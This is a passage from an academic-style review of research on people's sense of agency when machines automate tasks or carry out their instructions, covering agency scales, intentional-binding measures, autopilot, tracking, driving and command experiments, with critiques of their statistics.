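The two scores had a correlation of −0.39, and −0.38 in a second sample of 408 people. It would have been close to −1 if the second group were just the first in reverse. Tapal and colleagues suggest that negative agency is closer to general helplessness than to a lack of control. Negative agency was associated with obsessive-compulsive symptoms (a correlation of 0.35) after they allowed for depression and several related beliefs, while positive agency was not.

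Hurault, Broc and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Sense of Agency*, translated the scale into French and tested it on 517 people, mostly students. They found the same two factors but had to drop six of the 13 items. Some of the dropped items seem to have been ambiguous, because an "author" of actions can be the author of a crime, and an "automatic" movement can be either uncontrolled or easy. The table compares the two versions and reports their consistency as omega, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from what the items have in common. Researchers usually want an omega of at least 0.7.

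| | Hebrew original | French version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 13 | 7 |
| Consistency, positive agency | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Consistency, negative agency | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Correlation after two months, positive agency | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Correlation after two months, negative agency | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The two-month correlations are not quite comparable, because Tapal and colleagues used a method that corrects for measurement error, which raises the figure. Hurault and colleagues also give higher stability figures, 0.78 and 0.72, and call them good. But these are for the average of two sessions, so the lower pair is the right guide for a researcher who tests people once. Hurault and colleagues describe the French version's construct validity as "very poor" and say the scale needs improvement. Bart, Wenke and Rieger (2023), in *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale*, had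 better results, finding the same two factors, good consistency and moderate stability.

A researcher might give such a scale to people before and after their employer introduces an AI system, but one obstacle is random variation in scores. The total score on the French version runs from 7 to 49. Among the 62 people who took it twice, the average moved by 0.2 points, but the published figures imply that about a quarter of individuals moved by five points or more, up or down. A five-point fall in one clerk's score would therefore be weak evidence of a real change, but a two-point fall in the average of several hundred clerks would be hard to dismiss as random variation.

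The larger obstacle is that the items don't refer to particular situations. Tapal and colleagues left these out deliberately, to measure a "chronic" belief that a person carries from one situation to the next. A loan officer who now approves whatever the software recommends can still truthfully agree that they are in full control of what they do, since they walk, talk and cook dinner as before. The item "While I am in action, I feel like I am a remote controlled robot" describes a much stranger experience than deferring to a recommendation. A single technology could therefore take over most of a person's decisions at work and barely change their score.

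General beliefs may also be a poor guide to particular experiences. Dewey and Knoblich used a questionnaire to measure participants' locus of control, a related belief about whether their own actions or outside forces determine what happens in their lives. Scores had almost no correlation with the trial ratings (−0.005 and 0.02). To detect the effect of one technology, researchers need to ask about the tasks it changed. Tapal and colleagues suggest adapting their items to track daily or even hourly changes, which researchers could do with short surveys by phone.

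### What can distort the answers

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* calls the experience of agency "phenomenologically thin" compared with vision. People asked to rate such a faint experience will probably rely on other cues, including guesses about what the experimenter wants. Lush and Dienes (2019) warn of this in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, and add that asking people to reflect on their agency might change the experience. Participants who rate "control" just after seeing both a manual and an automated condition can easily work out the hypothesis.

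Some studies come close to telling participants the answer. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) adapted six items from the Sense of Agency Scale to household robots. The researchers showed 21 people descriptions of four robots and asked them to imagine using each. One description began "You have full control over Robot D's motions", and one of the questions asked how much control the person would have. Robot D got the highest ratings. On the five-point scale, ratings were an estimated 0.87 points lower for a robot that the user had taught but that then acted by itself, and 2.00 points lower for a robot that a remote professional operated. The description of the taught robot also promised that it would follow the user's preferences and that the user could take over, so the difference between these two robots is weak evidence that people mind a stranger's control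 more than a machine's autonomy, though that is plausible. The ratings show that participants understood the descriptions, and perhaps what they would expect to feel, but not how operating the robots would actually feel, because participants only imagined using them.

Good and bad results can also affect ratings, because people like to take credit for successes and avoid blame for failures. Reis, Weller and Muth (2022), in *To follow or not to follow*, found higher agency ratings after positive outcomes than after negative ones, while binding was stronger after negative outcomes. But in *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, explicit ratings depended only on whether the action was voluntary. Still, a comparison between people working with and without an AI system should hold the quality of the results constant, or at least measure it.

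People's standards for what counts as control can also change over time. Suppose an office worker rates their control over their letters at 6 out of 7 when they write every word. When an assistant starts drafting the letters, the rating falls to 4. Two years later the assistant also sends them, but the worker answers 6 again because being able to stop any letter before it goes out now seems like a lot of control. Someone looking only at the ratings couldn't tell that the worker has stopped comparing themselves with a person who writes letters.

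Statistical checks can detect only some changes in how people interpret the questions. Hurault and colleagues tested whether men and women interpreted the French items in the same way, and researchers can run the same test on answers from different years. It would detect a change in the meaning of one item relative to the others. But if people's standards shifted equally on every item, the test could not distinguish that shift from a real change in felt agency. Researchers could also ask people to rate a few fixed, fully described cases, and compare those ratings with people's answers about themselves.

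### Whether ratings agree with binding

Because of these weaknesses, many researchers would like to use binding instead of questions. Dewey and Knoblich tested whether the two measures agree. In the task that measured binding, each of their 78 participants pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 ms later, and then reproduced the delay by holding down the space bar. For comparison, participants also reproduced the delay between two tones that the computer played.

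A second task used another implicit measure, sensory attenuation, which is the tendency for sensations people produce themselves to seem weaker. Participants compared the loudness of two successive tones, the first triggered either by them or by the computer. In each task, they also rated how confident they were that their presses had produced the tones. If all these measures reflected the same sense of agency, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others.

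| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Binding at one delay and binding at another | 0.41 to 0.72 |
| Ratings in the two tasks | 0.33 |
| Binding and ratings in the same task | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Sensory attenuation and ratings in the same task | 0.17 |
| Sensory attenuation and binding | 0.13 to 0.25 |

Only the correlations in the first two rows were statistically significant. Dewey and Knoblich concluded that binding and attenuation, as they measured them, should not stand in for explicit ratings.

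The study was too small to rule out a modest relationship. With 78 people, an observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.38. Noise also pulls correlations towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If the rating had a hypothetical reliability of 0.5 and binding 0.6, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.22. Dewey and Knoblich raise another possibility, that the ratings might follow binding more closely when the cause of the tones is in doubt. Every press produced a tone, so it was obvious who was causing the tones, and most people gave medium or high ratings. They also wonder whether the clock procedure would give a different result from reproducing intervals.

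An experiment by Schwarz, Weller, Klaffehn and Pfister (2019) bears on that last point because it used the clock, according to *Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound*. Pfister (2021) cites it, along with Dewey and Knoblich's, among studies that found no correlation between binding and explicit judgements, whether across people or across one person's trials. Comparing one person's trials with each other is useful because it removes differences in how people use rating scales, since one person's 6 may be another's 8.

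Scores on general questionnaires also did not track temporal binding in two studies. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, scores on the Sense of Agency Scale were unrelated to binding among about 80 patients and healthy volunteers. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* found lower scores on the scale in people with stronger obsessive-compulsive tendencies, but their binding seemed intact.

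Some studies do find agreement. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* cites two with significant positive correlations and suggests that the wording of the question explains the conflict. Dewey and Knoblich asked about causing the tones, but binding might agree better with ratings of control or responsibility, as the bicycle example suggests. An experimenter could test this reasonable guess by asking all of the questions in the same task.

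### Different levels, or different things

Many researchers explain the poor agreement using Synofzik and colleagues' distinction between feeling and judgement. They think that binding and ratings measure different levels of one experience, and that a person can overrule the feeling with what they know. On this view, Dewey and Knoblich's participants would have given high ratings because they knew that the key produced the tone, however strongly they felt it. *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* fits this account. It reports that weakening people's belief in free will reduced binding but did not change ratings. The two measures can also move together. *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding* cites a 2017 study in which both binding and ratings of control rose as people had more actions to choose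 from.

The other interpretation is that the measures have little in common except the name. Binding would reflect the perception of causes and timing, and ratings would reflect beliefs about oneself. Dewey and Knoblich describe a 2011 experiment by Obhi and Hall in which one person started a movement and a second person was carried along. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported agency. If binding measures a feeling of agency, the second person felt agency over a movement they didn't make but didn't report it.

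Cases where the measures move in opposite directions are harder to dismiss as noise than missing correlations, because noise can hide a relationship but doesn't reliably make one average rise while the other falls. Reis and colleagues found this pattern when comparing good and bad outcomes, and Le (2026), in *Working with an online artificial partner*, found it when people believed they were sharing a task with an artificial agent. Defenders of the two-level account can reply that judgement overruled feeling in each case, but this explanation is ad hoc unless they can predict when that will happen. The weak correlation between binding and sensory attenuation is also a problem for the account, because both measures are supposed to capture the lower level.

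The meaning of a binding result depends on whether binding measures the sense of agency. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual-reality experiment with 34 people, active movements produced no binding at any delay. The paper concludes that participants had no implicit sense of agency. If binding measures something else, they may have felt as much agency as anyone does, and the experiment didn't measure it. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, published in 2026, still describes the question as open. The evidence so far favours treating binding and ratings as separate results, so finding that automation lowers one does not show that it lowers the other.

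## How felt agency changes as machines take over control tasks

If binding and ratings can change independently, an experiment on automation should measure both. The first experiment in this line of research did so, but with very few participants.

### Four levels of autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) ran the flight-simulator experiment in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* with 13 people at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. None had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. At every level the computer detected the conflict and circled the other aircraft in red. The levels differed in who did the rest:

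| Level | Decides on a heading | Enters it with the scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each participant completed nine trials at each level. A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the new heading was engaged, showing whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

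The estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with each step that the computer took over. Both effects were very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. This statistic is the share of variation that automation accounts for after setting aside lasting differences between people and the effects of other factors. Within each person, longer estimates also went with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84, which Berberian and colleagues took as support for using binding to measure agency.

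The correlation shows that both measures respond to automation, but not that they measure the same thing. Each person's figure came from only four points, one per level, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four levels. Suppose someone's average estimates were 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 seconds and their ratings were 3, 1, 1 and 0. The correlation would be −0.92, even if nothing connected the two measures except the autopilot setting. With four points, one person's correlation would have to reach about −0.95 to pass the usual test of significance, and the group result is convincing only because the 13 correlations were so alike. The result also doesn't conflict with the weak correlations that Dewey and Knoblich found among people who all had the same control over the tones.

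Under full automation, participants had no button to press, so they estimated the time between a green light and the message instead. Kong and colleagues' participants gave longer estimates when there was no press, so estimates under full automation may have been longer partly because a light replaced the press.

This objection does not apply to the other three levels. At all three, participants pressed the same button and waited the same time for the same kind of message, yet their estimates were longer when the computer had chosen the heading, and longer still when it had also entered it. The traveller who clicked "Approve" was in much the same position as a participant at the third level, who supplied only the final press. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency over its outcome. But participants who had just worked out a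 heading and scrolled to it had also been busier, and may have paid less attention to the delay that followed. The experiment had no passive-press condition to rule this out, and it is uncertain how far binding measures agency.

Automation changed the estimates at delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds but had no significant effect at 0.75 seconds. This is surprising because most studies with simple key presses find the strongest binding at the shortest delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the range of delays at which binding occurs differs between tasks and depends on how quickly people expect the system to respond. They compare this with rats, which learn to avoid a food best when illness follows after a normal period of digestion. The idea is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

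The fall in ratings needs less explanation, because people who watched a computer fly the aircraft correctly reported that they had not caused the manoeuvre.

### A tipping point in assisted pointing

An autopilot takes over whole steps of a task, but software can also help with a step that the person is still performing. *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) tested this kind of help with a computer mouse. Participants chose one of two targets, moved the pointer to it and clicked, and a beep followed after 150, 400 or 700 ms. An algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearer target. With mild and medium help, it did this only while the person was moving the mouse, but with high help, the pointer moved to the target once it had left the starting area, even if the person's hand stopped.

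The 24 people in the analysis estimated the time between hitting the target and hearing the beep, 36 times at each level. Their average errors were:

| Level of help | Estimated delay minus actual delay |
|---|---|
| None | −17 ms |
| Mild | −16 ms |
| Medium | +10 ms |
| High | +5 ms |

Coyle and colleagues had expected agency to fall gradually, but the only significant difference between neighbouring levels of help was 26 ms, between mild and medium. They describe this as a possible tipping point, below which a computer can assist people without reducing their sense of agency. Participants' comments suggest they noticed even the mild help, so noticing it was not enough to weaken binding.

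The evidence for a sharp threshold is weak, because the overall test only just reached significance (p = 0.05) and the experiment tested no settings between mild and medium. It also collected no ratings of control. As in the autopilot experiment, the machine intervened before the interval that people were timing. The click produced the beep in the same way at every level, so the help must have affected how people connected their click with the beep, or how they attended to the two events.

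### When help makes people feel more in control

In a simple steering game, more help made people feel more in control. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked 17 students to guide a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. Each tap of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 ms. In half the trials, when the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored commands that would have turned it away. The students knew only that the dot would sometimes respond late or escape their control. After each trial, they rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

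| Delay | Commands ignored in assisted trials | Time to reach the square with help | Control rating with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Shorter | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Shorter | Higher |

The computer's help raised the ratings at the same delays where it improved performance. Only one student noticed that a large share of commands had no effect while the dot was heading for the square. Those commands were mistakes, so the students lost control that they would have used badly. The computer would have hindered a student who wanted to steer the dot somewhere else, but the task gave students no reason to try.

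Wen and colleagues think the students treated success as evidence of control, and call this *goal-directed inference*. A statistical model of the data fitted this account. Help had no direct effect on the ratings (a standardised coefficient of 0.00), only an indirect one through better performance (0.13). Longer delays lowered the ratings both directly (−0.25) and by making performance worse (−0.11). The model can't establish that performance caused the ratings, because the experimenters didn't control either one.

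A later experiment, reported in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), removed that weakness by making success independent of what participants did. People steered a dot, which responded with a delay, past obstacles to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue. Arriving while the target was white counted as success, and blue counted as failure. The steering was almost identical in both cases, yet people reported more control over the dot after a success. They must have revised their view of the steering once they knew the result.

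According to Wen and colleagues' review of driving automation, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) found that a computer's help increased participants' felt agency even when they were told about it. The review also describes a similar result from an earlier computer game by Metcalfe and Greene, in which players had to catch falling Xs with a box. In one condition the game counted near misses as hits, and players' ratings of control still followed their scores.

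### How much of the work a machine can do unnoticed

These experiments compared help with no help. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side, and the computer shrank their errors by a fixed percentage:

displayed error = (1 − a) × actual error

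Here a is the level of automation. If the joystick put the cursor 60 pixels from the centre, people saw it 40 pixels away at 33% automation, 6 pixels away at 90%, and exactly on the centre at 100%, when the joystick had no influence on its position. Rearranging the formula shows how the computer shared control:

cursor position = a × (centre of the bar) + (1 − a) × (position set by the joystick)

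At 90% automation, the person's hand contributed a tenth of the cursor's position. In two conditions, the computer instead made errors larger, by 33% in one and 66% in the other.

Nobody told the participants about the automation. For the first five seconds of each trial they tracked the bar with the cursor hidden, so that they wouldn't see the cursor move before they did. If they stopped moving the cursor for more than a second, it disappeared again. After each trial they rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7. Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. The first covered obstruction to 66% automation, and the second covered 80% to 95%. Both also included full manual control and full automation.

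| Level of automation | Control rating, compared with full manual control | Performance rating, compared with full manual control |
|---|---|---|
| −66% (errors enlarged) | Lower | Lower |
| −33% (errors enlarged) | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
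| 100% | Lower | Higher |

Ueda and colleagues summarise this as a boost to the sense of agency that begins to reverse above 90% automation. This slightly overstates the result, because only 33% automation produced ratings reliably above those for manual control. From 66% to 90%, the experiments detected no difference from manual control, though 30 people are too few to rule out a small one. Remarkably, the computer could still supply nine tenths of the cursor's position without a detectable fall in people's feeling of controlling it, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use that feeling as a warning of lost control.

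### What people predict and what they compare

The basic comparator model explains why automation should weaken the sense of agency. Sato and Yasuda found in *Illusion of sense of self-agency* that this sense depends largely on how much actual feedback differs from predicted feedback. When a machine ignores or alters a person's commands, that difference should grow and the sense of agency should fade.

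To explain why help can have the opposite effect, researchers add a second comparison. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022) interprets its results using the modified comparator model, in which people also compare how well they did with their expectation about the goal. In the steering game, the first comparison is about whether the dot turned 10 degrees after a tap, and the second is about whether it reached the square quickly. When the computer ignored mistaken commands, the results matched the first expectation less closely and the second more closely.

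How much each comparison counts depends on its reliability, according to the theory of *cue integration*, which Wen and colleagues take from Moore and Fletcher (2012). A simplified version for two cues is

felt agency = w × match + (1 − w) × success

where match is how well the movement fitted the prediction, success is how well the person did, and w is the weight on the match. Help then raises felt agency whenever

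(1 − w) × gain in success > w × loss of match

Suppose the machine's help lowers match from 0.9 to 0.7 but raises success from 0.5 to 0.9 (invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1). If the machine responds instantly and people can easily check each movement, the weight on match, w, might be 0.8, and felt agency falls from 0.82 to 0.74. If the response is slow and hard to follow, w might be 0.3, and the same help raises felt agency from 0.62 to 0.84. Success can outweigh mismatch because people rely little on a comparison they can't make accurately.

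Independent research provides some support for combining cues in this way. Sato, in *Both motor prediction and conceptual congruency between preview and action-effect*, found that explicit judgements of agency depend both on motor prediction and on whether an effect matches something people saw beforehand. Success may also interfere with the motor comparison directly, because people seem to check less closely when they are doing well. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2017) found that help that improved performance made people less likely to notice the delay between their commands and the response, and that noticing fewer delays was associated with more felt agency.

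The steering game is weaker evidence for the weights than Wen and colleagues suggest. They argue that help didn't raise ratings at 100 ms because people could reliably compare their key presses with the dot's movements, so they didn't need to rely on success. But help didn't improve performance at 100 ms either, so there was no extra success to rely on. And if people had been comparing every key press with the dot's response, losing almost a third of their commands should have lowered their ratings, but the ratings hardly changed.

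For the joystick experiments, the arithmetic is more revealing. If people predict that the cursor will be where their joystick would have put it, then

mismatch = a × actual error

Someone who is consistently 60 pixels off faces a mismatch of 20 pixels at 33% automation, 54 at 90%, 57 at 95% and 60 at 100%. The mismatch barely grows at the point where the ratings drop, so the basic model doesn't explain the drop unless people's tracking changes. Ueda and colleagues found that it did change, with the joystick straying further from the target as automation increased. Automation probably caused this by hiding people's mistakes. At 95%, someone whose hand is 200 pixels off sees an error of only 10 pixels and has almost nothing to correct, but the mismatch is 190 pixels. In a follow-up analysis, larger mismatches went with lower ratings of control.

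This explanation keeps the weights fixed. Ueda and colleagues also offer one in which the weights change, because the motor comparison is too ambiguous to count for much at 33% automation but becomes reliable at 95%, when errors are large. Nobody measured its reliability separately, though, and a theory whose weights can be adjusted after the fact will fit almost any curve. Ueda and colleagues suggest a better test, using something like a tanker, which responds so slowly that its movements are hard to predict. If reliability sets the turning point, people steering one should keep their sense of agency beyond 90% automation.

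The autopilot results fit the comparator model less well. At the three levels with a button to press, participants could see the new heading before they engaged it, and the system responded to the press in the same way, so it is hard to see where a motor prediction would have failed. However, participants had lost the earlier steps of forming the plan and entering it. Cue integration can treat these steps as additional cues. This is plausible, but it shows again how easily the theory can be adjusted to fit new results.

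### Feeling in control of something that runs by itself

People can keep some sense of agency even when a machine does everything and they know it might. Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, asked 27 people to press a key to brake a circle sliding across a screen. In three quarters of the trials, the circle stopped by itself and the key had no effect. Participants knew this would happen in some trials, but not in which ones. In some blocks they aimed for a marked goal, and in others they stopped the circle wherever they liked. The circle either stopped abruptly or slowed gradually, as a car does.

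People rated their sense of having stopped the circle from 1 to 100, and ratings were higher overall when the key really worked. Giving people a goal and making the stop gradual each narrowed this difference, and with both present it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.067). The difference narrowed because people felt more agency over automatic stops and less over the stops they caused. The machine was programmed to stop the circle near the goal, so the result often matched what people were trying to do, and the gradual stop hid the moment when braking began.

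In about half of the automatic trials with a goal and a gradual stop, people pressed the key after the circle had started to slow. Their average rating in those trials was 54.5, no lower than the 49.1 they gave when they had pressed beforehand. With a sudden stop, a late press was easier to notice, and it lowered the average rating from 55.3 to 23.9.

In half of the automatic trials in their 2022 experiments, Nakashima and Kumada made the circle flash white when the participant pressed the key. The flash had no effect on the braking. On a scale from 0 to 10, it raised participants' average rating of how strongly they felt they had stopped the circle from 5.82 to 6.08. A flash at a random moment lowered the rating from 5.91 to 5.54. The automatic stops were equally accurate with and without the flash, and people pressed the key at the same times, so neither success nor a shorter delay can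 explain the difference. The effect recurred with 24 new people, but not when participants knew that they controlled every stop. Perhaps people who suspect a machine is in charge treat any response to their own action as evidence that it isn't.

The flash had a small effect. Automatic stops without a flash already scored 5.82, only about one point below the 6.80 that the same people gave for real ones. Nakashima and Kumada report that the flash helped most in people who had lost the most agency to the automation, with a correlation of 0.43. This correlation should be treated with caution because they calculated both the loss and the gain by subtracting a person's rating for automatic stops without a flash. If that rating happens to be too low, both differences come out too large, so random error alone would produce some positive correlation.

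A designer can also preserve agency more openly, by making the machine easier to predict. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), people avoided a cloud of moving dots by going left or right, sometimes choosing freely and sometimes with the computer imposing the choice. One version of the system displayed its confidence in its answer, and another did not. The 34 people in the analysis showed more binding when the system displayed its confidence. Their binding also varied with the system's reliability, but only when they could see the confidence figures. The sense of agency here responded to real information about the machine, whereas the flash carried no information about who had stopped the circle.

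### At the wheel

Current driving assistance systems blend the driver's steering with the car's. In a simulator study that Wen and colleagues describe in their review, the system steered only when the car was leaving the road, yet drivers reported less agency than when they drove manually. The steering game might suggest the opposite result, since the system corrected only mistakes. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to how easily drivers could tell when the system stepped in. Someone steering a dot with a half-second delay can't easily distinguish an ignored command from a slow one.

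Felt agency also depends on how a machine helps. A review by Wen and colleagues describes a remotely operated construction machine whose software blended an ideal path with the operator's own movements. Performance improved, and operators felt about as much agency as under manual control. When the software instead gave what the review calls goal-directed assistance, their sense of agency fell sharply. Wen and colleagues conclude that an operator needs to see both that the machine follows their movements from moment to moment and that it achieves what they intended.

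Engineers care about this because drivers who feel that the car is driving may stop preparing to act. In one study in the review, people took longer to brake in an emergency when using cruise control. In another, reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but drivers still failed to prevent a crash. Wen and colleagues suspect that a missing sense of agency is part of the reason. The evidence is indirect, since slower braking could also come from having to move a resting foot. Neither finding shows that raising felt agency would make drivers react faster.

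Raising felt agency could even be dangerous. A self-driving car usually works toward the driver's goal, and it brakes and turns gradually. These two features preserved felt agency over the sliding circle. Nakashima and Kumada think a driver might therefore feel strongly in control when the car stops exactly at the line, and warn that this feeling could encourage carelessness. Drivers may not be ready to take over if they feel no agency, but they may also fail to realise that they need to if they wrongly feel in control.

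It is hard to tell which of these is happening in a moving car, because questioning the driver interrupts the driving and measuring binding requires an unnatural delay between steering and the car's response. Wen and colleagues suggest having the car make a tiny steering error and checking whether the driver corrects it. A correction would show that the driver is still monitoring the car, which is arguably more useful to know than how the driver feels.

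### What decides the direction

Ueda and colleagues' curve, in which a little automation raises felt agency and a lot lowers it, doesn't clearly reconcile the autopilot experiment with the steering game, although Vantrepotte and colleagues present it that way. In the autopilot experiment, the first step of automation already lowered agency, even though the person still entered the heading and engaged it. The two studies also use different scales. One counts the steps a computer performs and the other measures how much it reduces an error, so we can't tell whether choosing a heading for someone is more or less automation than removing a third of their tracking error.

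Differences in measurement explain at most part of the conflict. The studies in which help raised agency used ratings, while the pointing experiment used interval estimates, so help may raise the judgement of agency while weakening binding. However, ratings fell in both the autopilot experiment and the driving simulator, which counts against this as a full explanation.

The kind of help seems to matter more than the amount. In the steering and tracking games, people kept acting throughout, the computer served a goal they already had, and its corrections were hard to distinguish from their own movements, so they had little reason to credit the better result to anyone but themselves. In the cockpit, the computer visibly took over whole steps, beginning with the decision. The driving simulator is the most useful case for separating these features. Drivers kept their goal and most of the steering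 but felt less agency, apparently because they could detect the interventions. Noticing a machine intervene seems to reduce felt agency, while knowing in general that it is helping does less damage, as Inoue and colleagues' participants showed.

It is less clear whether losing the decision would reduce felt agency if the machine's part were equally hard to detect. The flight simulator could test this with two conditions. In one, participants would choose a heading and the computer would adjust it to a safer one without telling them. In the other, the computer would propose the heading and participants would enter it. If the computer succeeded equally often in both and participants gave both estimates and ratings, any remaining difference between the conditions would show how much forming the plan contributes to felt agency. Participants who chose the heading might well feel more in control,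 even if the computer changed it every time.

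## How felt agency changes when people instruct an AI or share a task with one

In the steering, tracking and flying experiments, people kept working while a machine helped. Someone who instructs an AI agent may do nothing further. Managers and officers have long instructed other people in this way, and psychologists studied how this works between two people before replacing one of them with a computer.

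### Leaders and followers

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, seated two people side by side with one key each. The leader pressed whenever they liked, and a tone followed after 100 to 600 ms. The tone was the signal for the follower to press as fast as possible. In a second experiment, the follower's press also produced a tone, so the full chain was:

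leader's press → first tone → follower's press → second tone

Participants knew which interval to attend to, but learned only at the end of each trial which of them had to estimate it. They swapped roles halfway through.

Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the interval between the leader's press and the first tone, and for the second interval, between the first tone and the follower's press. The difference for the second interval was small among the 28 people in the first experiment (p = 0.048 on a one-sided test) and clearer among the 23 analysed in the second experiment (p = 0.007). Pfister and colleagues infer that people feel some agency over what another person does at their prompting. Leaders and followers did not differ for the last interval, between the follower's press and the second tone, which Pfister and colleagues take as a sign that neither felt agency over the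 final outcome.

The last inference is shaky, because the estimates would also be equal if both people showed the same amount of binding. Followers pressed a key and heard a tone, so it would be odd if they showed none of the binding that key presses normally produce. The middle interval is also hard to interpret, because the follower was hurrying to press a key during it while the leader only waited. The follower's estimates may have been longer for reasons unrelated to the leader's agency.

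### Orders and obedience

Pfister's leaders could only set off the next event. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, gave them a real decision. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, subordinate and "victim". The subordinate pressed one of two keys. One gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the subordinate five cents, and the other did neither. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 ms after either press, and the commander and the subordinate each estimated the delay. In one condition the subordinate chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander chose, the subordinate obeyed, and both earned the money. Afterwards the women rated how responsible they had felt. The averages for the 35 women in the analysis were:

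| Role | Who chose | Estimated delay | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Subordinate | 437 ms | 89% |
| Subordinate | Commander | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander | Commander | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander | Subordinate | 475 ms | – |

Obeying an order lengthened the subordinates' estimates by 50 ms and more than halved their felt responsibility. Giving the order did not shorten the commanders' estimates compared with watching, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is evidence against an effect. Caspar and colleagues had described a "socially optimistic" possibility, in which agency passes from the person who obeys to the person who commands, and a "socially pessimistic" one, in which it disappears. They conclude that their binding results fit the pessimistic possibility better.

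The ratings are more hopeful, because commanders felt about as responsible for the orders they gave as free subordinates felt for their own choices. Commanders lacked only binding, and they were also the only participants who didn't press a key. Antusch and colleagues' experiment with fingertip vibrations suggested that binding depends on movement, so the lack of movement may explain the commanders' result. The subordinates' result is harder to explain this way because they pressed a key in both conditions.

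A second experiment on command comes closer to instructing a machine. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had people order either another person or a simple mechanical device to press a button that delivered shocks. Binding did not differ between the two, although the researchers had expected commanders to have more sense of agency with the device, because people can shift some responsibility onto another person but hardly onto a machine. Binding also did not differ between participants who chose for themselves and those who merely relayed the experimenter's orders. A brain signal used to study responses to the victim's pain was stronger when the device carried out the order, so the change from person to device did have some effect on people. But if binding can't distinguish a person who decides from one who passes on a message, it isn't much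 use for measuring decision agency.

### Telling a computer what to do

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle adapted Pfister's chain by replacing the follower with a computer. In the first of two online experiments, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In the "specific" condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the "general" condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

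The second experiment removed the beep, so that the voice responded directly to the key press. To give people a reason to care about the outcome, it also replaced the square with a ghost that moved left or right to gain or lose ten points. Participants who could choose a direction picked the one that gained points in 99% of trials.

Participants estimated one interval per trial. Because errors in such estimates depend on the interval's length, the researchers first used a regression to predict each error from that length. They then analysed the residuals, the part of each error that the length did not explain:

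residual = estimation error − error predicted from the interval's length

A negative average residual counted as binding.

| Interval | First experiment (35 people) | Second experiment (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to beep | Below zero | No beep |
| Beep or key press to computer's voice | Not reliably different from zero | −42 ms |
| Computer's voice to movement | Above zero | +31 ms, not reliably different from zero (p = 0.059) |

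These results did not depend on whether the instruction was specific. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome.

That conclusion is doubtful because a standard regression leaves residuals that average zero across all the trials it covers. If the researchers had fitted a separate regression to each interval, the residuals for every interval would have averaged about zero, and −42 ms would have been impossible. They must therefore have pooled the intervals, and in a pooled regression one interval's average can be below zero only if another's is above zero.

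Suppose, with invented numbers, that people underestimate the gap between their key press and the voice by 150 ms, and the gap between the voice and the movement by 80 ms. If the two gaps are equally long and equally common, the average error is −115 ms, and subtracting it leaves residuals of −35 and +35 ms. The second gap then seems to show no binding, although people perceived it as 80 ms shorter than it was. If people instead overestimated the gaps by 80 and 150 ms, the residuals would be the same, and the first gap would seem to show binding although people perceived it as longer than it was.

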